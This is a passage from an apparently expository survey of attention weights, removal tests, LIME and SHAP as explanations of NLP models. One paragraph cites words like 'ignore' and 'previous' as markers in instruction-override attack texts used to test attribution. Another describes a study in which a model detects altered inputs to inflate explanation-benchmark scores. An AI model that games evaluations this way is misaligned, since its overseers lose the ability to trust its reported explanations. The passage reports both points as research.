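By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions and that no single answer covers every model and task. In their joint talk, they also read the adversary results less favourably, noting that even where the predictions changed relatively quickly, the changes were small, while the weights varied considerably between random seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already warned against a general verdict and urged researchers to run the tests for each task in a plain-language account on AIhub,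 *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020). Lopardo and colleagues add that both sides relied mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support.

### Whether uniqueness is a fair demand

An attention weight of 0.6 on "but" correctly records how heavily the model weighted that word in the sum, even if other weights would have given the same prediction. Similarly, a person who took the bus to work still took the bus, even if the train would have got them there at the same time.

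The stronger part of Jain and Wallace's argument depends on shuffling the attention weights. If most of the shuffled arrangements lead to the same prediction, the original arrangement made little difference to it. One alternative found by a deliberate search doesn't show this.

The switch example shows that uniqueness isn't enough for a good explanation either. Suppose the switch is 0, so that the output is x₂, and that x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1. The only weights that give the correct output of +1 are 1 on x₂ and 0 on the other two features. These weights leave out the switch, even though flipping it would change the output to −1. If x₁ were also +1, a weight of 1 on x₁ would work just as well, but the model would still have used x₂.

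So attention weights can accurately record how the model routed information even if other weights would give the same prediction, and being the only weights that give it would not be enough to make them an explanation of the output. The earlier objections to reading attention weights as attribution scores apply whether or not the weights are unique.

### Single texts and pairs of texts

Most of the tasks in this dispute involve a single text, where attention may be least important. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compares these with two-text tasks and translation. The researchers made the weights equal, either from the start of training or only after it, and also shuffled the trained weights. The table shows how each intervention changed their recurrent models' accuracy, in percentage points, or BLEU score for translation.

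| Task | Original result | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

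On tasks with a single text, a model trained without learned attention weights performs almost as well as one trained with them. If a model was trained with learned weights, changing them afterwards lowers its performance more, because its other parts have adapted to them. On tasks with pairs of texts and on translation, performance drops a lot in every case.

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by comparing attention over a single text to a gate, which multiplies the content at each position by a number computed from the same text. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other. They conclude that the weights reflect the model's reasoning with two texts but not with one. The comparison with a gate doesn't establish this, because a gate can also determine which word decides a prediction. The small losses with equal weights are better evidence for their conclusion.

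The large losses don't show that the weights explain the answer either. In the model for sentence pairs, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. The weights are necessary in this model, but a heatmap of them covers only the first sentence and leaves out the second, which determined the weights, just as the selector's weights leave out the switch.

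Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, they used 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. On film reviews, the annotators judged the words relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled ones, but the model was still right 84% of the time with shuffled weights. On bAbI, a set of artificial questions about short stories, it was right only 24% of the time with shuffled weights. The film reviews show again that a heatmap can look convincing even when the prediction hardly depended on the weights.

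Transformers don't follow this division between tasks. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in successive layers of BERT, accuracy dropped substantially even for single texts. This fits the design of a transformer, which has no recurrent network to move information between positions. Attention matters more in such a model, but this doesn't mean the weights of one layer explain its output.

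### Transformers that match brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple artificial task to work out which attention patterns a transformer needs. The task is based on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. For instance, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The next closing bracket must match the last bracket that is still open, so one would expect the attention weights to concentrate on that open bracket.

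Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with equal weights on all positions so far. The first layer can label each bracket with its type and depth. If the second layer gives an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket opposite value vectors, the two cancel out in the sum, so only the brackets that are still open contribute. The rest of the network can then identify the bracket required for the prediction. In practice, networks with equal weights were over 99% accurate. The value vectors and later steps handle the structure of the brackets entirely, and the attention weights contain no information about it.

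Ordinary training didn't reliably produce the expected pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points and compared their second-layer attention weights on the same string, using the sum of squared differences. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 between random patterns. All the networks were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training.

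These numbers describe differences between networks. They don't mean that one could insert random weights into a finished network without harm, because each network had learned value vectors that suited its own attention pattern. The variation also depends on the design. With a fixed first layer that provided only the type and depth of each bracket, the average difference fell to 0.24.

Networks that were equally accurate on familiar strings may still have learned different methods. Wen and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, then tested some of these networks on strings of 400 to 500. Networks in which matching brackets cancelled out more fully did better, and training that encouraged this cancellation improved the results. Two attention patterns that lead to the same predictions on one set of inputs may therefore lead to different predictions on another.

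Lopardo and colleagues cite similar results for other tasks. In one study, a transformer learned the topics of texts almost optimally with equal attention weights because other parts of the network compensated. In another, transformers could learn to count tokens in two ways, one with attention weights that depended strongly on the tokens and one with weights that hardly did.

### Shifting attention in language models

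The early experiments mostly tested classifiers rather than language models, which predict one token after another. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) shifted the attention weights of four small language models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA 3.2) towards articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. These function tokens might help a model retain information from earlier in the text. If they are useful because of their attention weights, increasing those weights should help.

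The researchers added a constant δ to the scores of all function tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head. The largest δ, 2, multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by about 7.4, but the softmax then divides by a larger total. The average weight on function tokens rose by 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT. These are relative increases, so only a small share of all attention moved.

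Dangal and Shakya found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model. In OPT, improvements at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. The larger LLaMA model got worse, but they ran both LLaMA models with only two random seeds. They conclude that average attention describes a computation without controlling it, and that function tokens matter through the information in their hidden states. As evidence, they report that inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions in GPT-2 and OPT less than inserting random words did.

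The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. It is also unclear what the results measure, because they are in percentage points of "degradation", and the formula for degradation describes how attention weights fall with distance, not how well the model predicts.

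In a separate test, Dangal and Shakya measured behaviour directly. They gave OPT and a smaller LLaMA model four invented facts and checked whether each model ranked the correct name above the three others. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA in 58.5%. Between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, the average attention weight fell by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA, so the model whose weight fell less also succeeded more often. This suggests that the results agree with the attention weights, although Dangal and Shakya present them as the opposite of what the weights would predict.

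The way each model's results change with distance fits their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its average attention weight fell. But moving the fact further back also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. And because the intervention changed every head in the same way, benefits in some heads may have offset harm in others.

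## What happens when the highest-scoring inputs are removed

A rank correlation counts every word in a text, but someone looking at a heatmap usually notices only the few strongest colours. Removal tests check whether those few words matter by deleting the highest-scoring words, running the model again and measuring how far its confidence falls. The same test works for attention weights, gradients, LIME and SHAP, without using any one method's ranking as the standard for the others.

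### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

The two most common measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets whose creators include both Jain and Wallace. Let *m*(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it receives the text *x*, and let *r* be the highest-scoring words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

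where *x* \ *r* is the text without those words. High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without the words. Sufficiency works the other way round: a low value is good, because it means that the words alone are enough to keep the prediction.

The prediction for "slick but hollow" is negative, so *m* can be the output with its sign reversed. This gives the complete review a value of 0.2.

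| Highest-scoring word | Chosen by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| but | attention | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| hollow | leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values | 0.2 − (−0.571) = 0.771 | 0.2 − 2 = −1.8 |

"Hollow" is much better on both measures. The table ranks words by how strongly they favour the negative prediction. If words were ranked by absolute value instead, "slick" would come first in the Shapley ranking, and removing that word makes the prediction more negative. The tester therefore has to decide whether to use the signs of the scores, a choice that doesn't arise with attention weights.

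For a single word, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out effect on the predicted class, so no method can score higher than leave-one-out on a one-word test. If *r* contains several words, the measure can also detect the joint effect of redundant words such as "dull" and "boring", which leave-one-out misses.

The result also depends on how many words the tester removes. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either the average number of words that people marked as reasons in that dataset, or an average over several levels:

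$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\bigl[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k)\bigr]$$

Here *r*₀ is empty, and the other five sets contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way.

A deletion curve shows the whole course of the removal, with the share of words removed on one axis and the model's output or accuracy on the other. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, replace 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words with a placeholder, starting with the highest scores. They then compute

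$$\text{area under the points } \bigl(i,\; P_0 - P_i\bigr), \qquad i = 0, 10, \ldots, 100$$

where P_i is the model's performance on the whole dataset with *i* per cent of the words masked. A steep early drop gives a large area. They applied this to gradients, LIME and other post-hoc methods but not to attention.

### Zeroing a weight and deleting a word

Some tests set a word's attention weight to zero instead of deleting the word. In the film review model, both methods give the same result, because the model processes each word separately and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In most networks the results differ, because the hidden states at other positions still contain information from that word.

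In the earlier two-word example without a skip connection, word 1 supplies 82% of the final content, most of it through position 2. Setting the weight on position 1 to zero and rescaling gives position 2 all the weight, but word 1 still supplies 80% of the content. Deleting word 1 from the text would remove its contribution completely.

Zeroing an attention weight tests whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer. A heatmap suggests that the weights rank the words themselves, and deleting a word tests that.

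A network's design can make the two tests equivalent. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The model represents each sentence of the case description separately, ignores sentence order, and computes a separate set of weights over the sentences for each law. Deleting a sentence only removes its term from the softmax and the weighted sum, so the weight on a sentence applies only to that sentence's content.

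### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019) ran the best-known tests with zeroed weights in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time. They tested whether attention ranks the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance, which they call the lowest standard one might expect of it.

Serrano and Smith trained six models on each of four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions with ten topics, IMDB film reviews with ten ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five ratings each. Three of the models had a single attention layer over all the words. The other three were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and for these Serrano and Smith tested only the weights on sentences. Each group of three had one model with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder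 that mixed each word or sentence only with its near neighbours, and one with no encoder.

After a weight was set to zero, the others were rescaled. Without this step, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and that shrinking might cause the change in output.

The first test compared the effect of zeroing the largest attention weight with that of zeroing another weight chosen at random. Zeroing the largest weight usually changed the predicted probabilities more. Most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. However, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, their effects were often nearly the same.

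"Is Attention Interpretable?" also reports how often the predicted class changed when either the most heavily weighted sentence or a random sentence was removed. For the hierarchical recurrent models, neither removal changed the class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. In about 8% to 12% of texts, the class changed only when the most heavily weighted sentence was removed, and in about 1% to 3%, only when the random sentence was. Attention is clearly better than chance at finding sentences that affect the class. Still, a user who takes the most heavily weighted sentence to be the reason for the classification would usually find that the model predicts the same class without it, partly because a text can contain several sentences that are each enough to decide its class.

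Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In the film review, the attention ranking puts "but" first and "hollow" second. Removing "but" leaves the prediction negative, and then removing "hollow" makes it positive. A ranking that starts with "hollow" needs only one removal.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) compares the attention order with three others: a random order, an order based on the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to each attention weight, and an order based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. The gradient depends on the content at each position. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order to change the model's prediction, but in many cases it needed far more than the two orders that used gradients. In ten of the 16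 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

The number of removals needed to change the prediction was also surprisingly high. In some models, the predicted class of the median text did not change until nearly all the weights had been removed. Most weights in a long text are tiny, so the few that stand out in a heatmap were often not enough to explain the decision.

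Models that mixed words only with their neighbours changed their predicted class after far fewer removals than recurrent models did, and models without an encoder changed it after fewer still. In the models without an encoder, ranking words by attention generally worked as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with their average encoder, and it supports the view that mixing is a major reason for attention's poor results. Mixing can't be the only reason, because even without an encoder, ranking words by weights and gradients combined often took fewer removals than ranking them by weights alone.

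In their appendix, Serrano and Smith report a result more favourable to attention. When they removed only the top item of each ranking, removing the item with the largest weight changed the class more often than removing the item with the largest gradient in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient ranking's overall advantage must therefore come mostly from texts where several items have to be removed to change the class. Removing the item with the largest product of weight and gradient changed the class more often than removing the item with the largest weight in all 24 models, as the formula for attention would suggest.

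These tests leave out texts whose predicted class never changed, even after the researchers removed everything. They also work only for tasks with a few classes. A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens, and almost any change might alter its prediction, so the number of removals needed to alter it would be a poor measure of importance.

### Attention, gradients and LIME on the same texts

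DeYoung and colleagues deleted words instead of zeroing weights. Their model passed the text through BERT, then an LSTM, then a single attention layer. For the two datasets with very long documents, they replaced BERT with simpler word vectors. They scored the words of each text with attention weights, gradients and LIME, and used a random order, averaged over ten runs, as a baseline. Each cell of the table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

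| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
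| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

On comprehensiveness, attention beats the random order on six of the seven datasets but never beats gradients or LIME. On sufficiency, it beats the random order on three datasets and ties with it on one. It beats gradients on five but never beats LIME.

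Averaged over the seven datasets, comprehensiveness is 0.19 for LIME, 0.09 for gradients, 0.06 for attention and 0.04 for the random order. More than half of attention's small advantage over the random order comes from the film reviews. On FEVER the difference is only 0.003, which could easily be chance. The words with the largest attention weights were therefore hardly more necessary to most of these predictions than words picked at random.

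Attention did well on the film reviews, however. When the model was given only the words that attention selected, its confidence fell by 0.097 on average, almost the same as with LIME's words and much less than with random words (0.330). On e-SNLI, though, the words that attention selected preserved the prediction less well than random words did. The e-SNLI averages are rough because the texts have only about 16 tokens, so the three lowest levels each cover fewer than two tokens.

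The first two rows provide little evidence about any method because the models for Evidence Inference and BoolQ performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47. DeYoung and colleagues note that the differences between orders tend to be marginal for such models.

LIME also has an advantage on this test that is unrelated to faithfulness, because it calculates its scores by removing words, just as the test does. The advantage isn't decisive, since gradients don't involve removing words and still had higher comprehensiveness than attention on every dataset. In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, gradient methods also did better than LIME on the deletion curves. But LIME's large lead over attention in the table probably overstates how much better it reflects the model's computation.

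*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) later reported a similar result. LIME has higher comprehensiveness than attention on four of five datasets, in one case by 0.83 to 0.18. On the fifth, attention leads by 0.13 to 0.09, but attention's scores on that dataset are identical to those listed for another, which may be a copying error.

None of these comparisons includes SHAP. SHAP can rank words differently from LIME, so LIME's lead over attention doesn't show that SHAP would have the same lead.

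### Agreement with human highlights

Some studies cited as evidence against attention compared the scores with words that humans had highlighted. Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, trained an LSTM with attention to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis. They compared attention with LIME and with Anchors, which looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same while other words change. The table gives each method's F1 score for agreement with the human highlights and its time per sentence pair.

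| Method | Premise | Hypothesis | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 | not reported |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |

The extra terms rewarded the model for concentrating its weights on a few words, without using the human highlights.

Ordinary attention's F1 scores are well below those that highlighting every word would give. People had highlighted 18.5% of the words in the premises and 35.2% of those in the hypotheses, so highlighting every word would score about 31 and 52. For the premises, 20.0% of the words that attention selected were among the human highlights, hardly better than the 18.5% expected from picking words at random.

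These results concern plausibility, and a model may have good reason to use words that people didn't mark. In the comparison by DeYoung and colleagues, attention agreed with human highlights better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but did worse than LIME on every removal score.

Two of those five results look doubtful. On Evidence Inference, attention scored 0.506 for agreement, compared with 0.014 for the random order. The score is the area under a curve, and if all the words had tied weights, a common way of drawing the curve would give (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507. For BoolQ, the same calculation gives 0.537, close to the reported 0.525. Tied weights would also explain why attention did no better than chance when the researchers removed words from the Evidence Inference articles. Without these two datasets, attention leads LIME on three of the remaining five, which still shows that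 human agreement and removal scores can favour different methods.

### Evidence from translation

Attention does better in translation, the task for which researchers first introduced it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested how useful attributions are to another model. They used several methods to score how much each source word mattered to each word of the translation in two trained translation models. They then combined these scores with the attention scores of a smaller, untrained student model and measured how well the student learned to translate German, French and Arabic into English.

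Attention weights and Value Zeroing were two of the three methods that improved the student's BLEU score most. Value Zeroing sets a position's value vector to zero and measures the change. GradientShap (a fast approximation of SHAP), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT led to smaller and less consistent improvements.

This supports the claim that attention captures which source and target words belong together, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness for two reasons. First, the researchers computed some of the attributions with the correct translation as the target, so the scores could pass information about that translation to the student. They call this an oracle setting and treat the results only as a comparison between methods. Second, the design probably favours attention, because the student received the scores through its own attention mechanism. The researchers also trained another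 transformer to reproduce each method's scores. It reproduced attention scores most easily, and the methods whose highest scores it reproduced well were also the ones that helped the student most.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also summarise earlier work on translation, reporting that attention patterns correlate with word alignments but don't reproduce them faithfully. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), for instance, found systematic alignment errors in these weights and proposed ways to measure how much the source sentence and the words translated so far each contribute. These measurements matter because the next word depends on both, and a heatmap of the source sentence leaves out the words already translated.

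### Texts unlike those in training

The main objection to removal tests is that a text with words missing may be unlike anything the model was trained on. A film review cut down to "slick hollow", for example, isn't a normal review. If the model's confidence falls, the deleted word may have mattered, or the model may handle broken text badly. A deleted word may also seem unimportant only because the model responds strangely to what is left. Zhao and colleagues point to evidence that models can remain highly confident when the remaining words make no sense to a person.

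Setting attention weights to zero leaves the text intact but has a similar weakness, because the attention layer might never produce the resulting weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for the same reason.

Comparing a method's deletion order with a random order partly answers the objection that deletion damages the text. Random deletion damages it too, so only the difference between the two orders' effects counts as evidence. The control is incomplete because deleting "but" or "not" damages a sentence differently from deleting an adjective, and the methods may select different kinds of words.

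*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how much the problem can distort the scores. Reduced texts are so different from complete ones that a classifier can usually detect them. Accuracy in the study ranged from 78.6% to 99.8%, depending on the dataset and on whether attention or LIME had selected the words. A model can use such a detector to answer normally on complete texts and differently on reduced ones. On Evidence Inference, this raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 and LIME's from 0.16 to 0.66, while the F1 score stayed at 58.2.

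A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model's explanation is good, and comparing scores between models is risky. The trick matters less for comparisons like that of DeYoung and colleagues, who applied all the methods to the same ordinary model. If missing words distort that model's predictions, they do so for every method, though not necessarily to the same extent.

One response to this problem is Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester removes a given share of the highest-scoring features (here, words) from all samples, trains a new model on the altered samples, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in accuracy shows that useful information is gone.

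However, Fisher and colleagues' objection to training a second model without a feature applies here too. Once "dull" is removed, the new model can learn to rely on "boring", and the test would then suggest that "dull" was unimportant, even though it decided the original predictions. The new model may also learn from the pattern of gaps. If a method removes different kinds of words from positive and negative reviews, the gaps indicate the label, much as the position of a single pixel did for L2X.

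Another reply is to train the model on texts with missing words from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model learns to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced with a mask. It therefore learns to treat a mask as missing information, so a tester can remove tokens by masking them without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

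This avoids both problems with retraining. The model being tested is the one that made the prediction, and because the masks in training were random, their positions gave it no information about the answer.

Random masking still doesn't make every reduced text equally familiar to the model. A random mask will rarely hide all the decisive words of a long review and leave everything else, as a removal test does when the explanation method is good. The tester also needs control over training. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so training with masks may be acceptable for a new model. For a model already trained without masks, the tester has to delete words or insert placeholders, and part of the measured effect may come from the damage to the text.

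## How reliable LIME and SHAP are themselves

LIME did better than attention on most of the removal tests, so replacing attention with LIME seems natural. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues for such a change in general. Bastings and Filippova observed that most papers in the attention debate are about which input words mattered most for a prediction. The intended user is usually a model's developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a convincing one. Methods already built for this purpose typically take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe only one step of it. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since those researchers could have used the gradients in the first place.

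They had in mind gradients, relevance propagation and the removal of single words. They left out LIME because it takes a lot of computation, but their argument also applies to LIME and SHAP, since both run the complete model on every altered input.

The argument also depends on these alternatives being faithful. A method has to cover the whole computation to score input words properly, but it can still score them badly if it runs the model on unsuitable inputs or combines the outputs poorly. Bastings and Filippova didn't endorse any particular method, and they acknowledged that some had given unreliable results. They also doubted that scores for single words could ever fully explain a deep network's prediction.

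### What SHAP guarantees

Exact SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, as in the film review example. If the output for "slick but hollow" were −5 instead of −0.2, they would add up to −5. Attention weights would add up to 1 in both cases because of the softmax, so their total carries no information about the output.

The guarantee covers only the total. Scores of −0.2 for "slick" and 0 for the other two words would also add up correctly. KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up correctly however few versions of the text it samples, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate. LIME does not guarantee a correct total.

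### Random samples and the kernel

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently. For three words, its linear model has only four numbers to fit, a constant and three coefficients. Suppose one run happens to draw the complete review and the three versions with one word missing, and another draws the complete review and the three single words. Both runs fit their four versions perfectly, but they disagree even about the direction of "but":

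| Versions drawn | slick | but | hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete review and one word missing | +0.467 | +0.3 | −0.771 |
| Complete review and single words | +2.9 | −1.1 | −3.1 |

Real runs use far more copies, and their results vary less. But removing words from a review of 20 different words can produce over a million versions, and 5,000 copies cover less than half a per cent of them.

KernelSHAP has the same problem when it samples. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured how stable both methods are on decision models, a type of language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. He compared the word rankings from small samples with the same method's ranking from 1,024 versions. The table shows the average rank correlations over ten short inputs, for questions with several possible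 answers.

| Versions sampled | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 512 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Two separate runs with 512 versions would probably agree less than this, since both would be noisy. The figures also measure only stability. A method could give the same wrong ranking every time, and fixing the random seed would make a run repeatable but no more accurate.

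LIME's scores depend on σ, the width of its kernel, no matter how many samples it uses. If LIME uses all eight versions of "slick but hollow", with the cosine distance and no penalty, the score of "but" is +0.29 for σ = 0.15, +0.01 for σ = 0.25 and −0.51 for σ = 0.5. Each score is correct for its own definition of "nearby". With a narrow kernel, the score measures the effect of "but" in a nearly complete review, while a wide kernel also counts reviews of a single word. SHAP avoids this choice because its required properties determine the kernel.

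### The baseline and the scale of the output

SHAP users still have to choose what to compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey list an input of all zeros, the average of the data and a random sample of the training data among the common choices. This choice can change the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.01 for each year of age, and the patient is 60. Age has a SHAP value of +0.10 if the patient is compared with all of a hospital's patients, whose average age is 50, but −0.10 if the patient is compared with only the heart patients, whose average age is 70. Both values are correct, so readers can't interpret a chart of SHAP values that leaves out the comparison group.

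The scale of the output also matters. Delaunay describes a note about an emergency patient with two warning signs, each of which is almost enough for the model to classify the case as urgent. Removing one of them lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, because it was already close to its maximum. On the log-odds scale, which has no maximum, the same change is a large fall, from 4.5 to 2.8.

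He tested both scales on texts that try to override a system's instructions, where certain words, such as "ignore" and "previous", mark the attack. Changing only the scale, from probabilities to log-odds, raised the share of these words among KernelSHAP's highest-scoring words from 8.7% to 22.8%. With leave-one-out, the share was 32.8%. The low percentages don't prove that the scores were unfaithful, because the model may have had good reason to use other words.

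People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, whether these consist of attention weights or of LIME and SHAP scores.

### Correlated features

When two features carry the same information, SHAP may divide the credit between them or give it all to one. Suppose half of a hospital's patients smoke, and a nicotine test is positive for exactly those patients. Both features, smoking and the test result, are 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. The three models in the table all output 10 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, so nobody could tell them apart using real patients.

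The SHAP values for a smoker depend on whether one draws missing values independently of the known features (marginal removal) or only values that fit them (conditional removal).

| Model | Marginal: smoking | Marginal: test | Conditional: smoking | Conditional: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × smoking | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 × smoking + 5 × test | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 × smoking − 10 × test | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

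Conditional removal gives the test a score of 2.5 even in the model that ignores it, because a positive test implies that the patient smokes. Marginal removal correctly gives it 0 there. In the last model, however, marginal removal produces scores of 10 and −5, partly because it runs the model on smokers with a negative test. No such patients exist, but the model would output 20 for them.

Splitting the credit can also change a ranking. If age scored 3, it would rank above smoking and the test, which score 2.5 each, even though the information those two share is worth 5.

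Researchers disagree about which kind of removal is right. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites Aas and colleagues' argument that marginal removal can lead to incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish between observing a feature's value and setting it, and argue that dropping a feature from a model calls for marginal removal. The theory behind the SHAP software used conditional removal and treated marginal removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider that approximation the correct method and attempts to "improve" it flawed.

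Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument about what a model computed, since a faithful score for a feature the model ignores should be 0. However, some of their scores depend on how the model treats impossible inputs.

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes assigning credit using knowledge of which features cause which. Smoking causes a positive test, so it would receive credit even in a model that uses only the test, while the test would receive none in a model that uses only smoking. A doctor may want this kind of explanation, but it requires causal knowledge that the model doesn't contain.

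The words of a sentence also depend on one another, so LIME and SHAP have the same difficulty with text.

### What a score doesn't reveal about changing a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive SHAP value is not reliable evidence that raising the feature would raise the model's output. Suppose a model's output depends only on age, averages 0.1 over the background data, and is 0.3 for a patient aged 60. The SHAP value of age for this patient must then be +0.2, because no other feature contributes to the difference. The output could be rising at 60, or it could have peaked at 55 and be falling. The SHAP value would be the same in both cases, although one more year of age would raise the output in the first and lower it in the second.

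The theorem generalises this example to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where X is drawn from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. For such a method, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the given input, or whether it responds to the feature at all. A sum that must account for the whole distance from the baseline leaves the model's behaviour near the input open.

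The result also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the type of model can represent almost any piecewise linear function, as many neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, and the gradient gives the right answer for very small changes. It also doesn't apply to LIME, which isn't complete, but Bilodeau and colleagues count LIME among the methods that approximate a model near one input, which become unreliable for larger changes.

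The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so it doesn't show that SHAP is as bad as guessing for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested such methods on eight datasets of tables and images, and found that they can fail on average too. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. One clinical study they cite concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain trial eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. Those values alone can't support that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't refute it.

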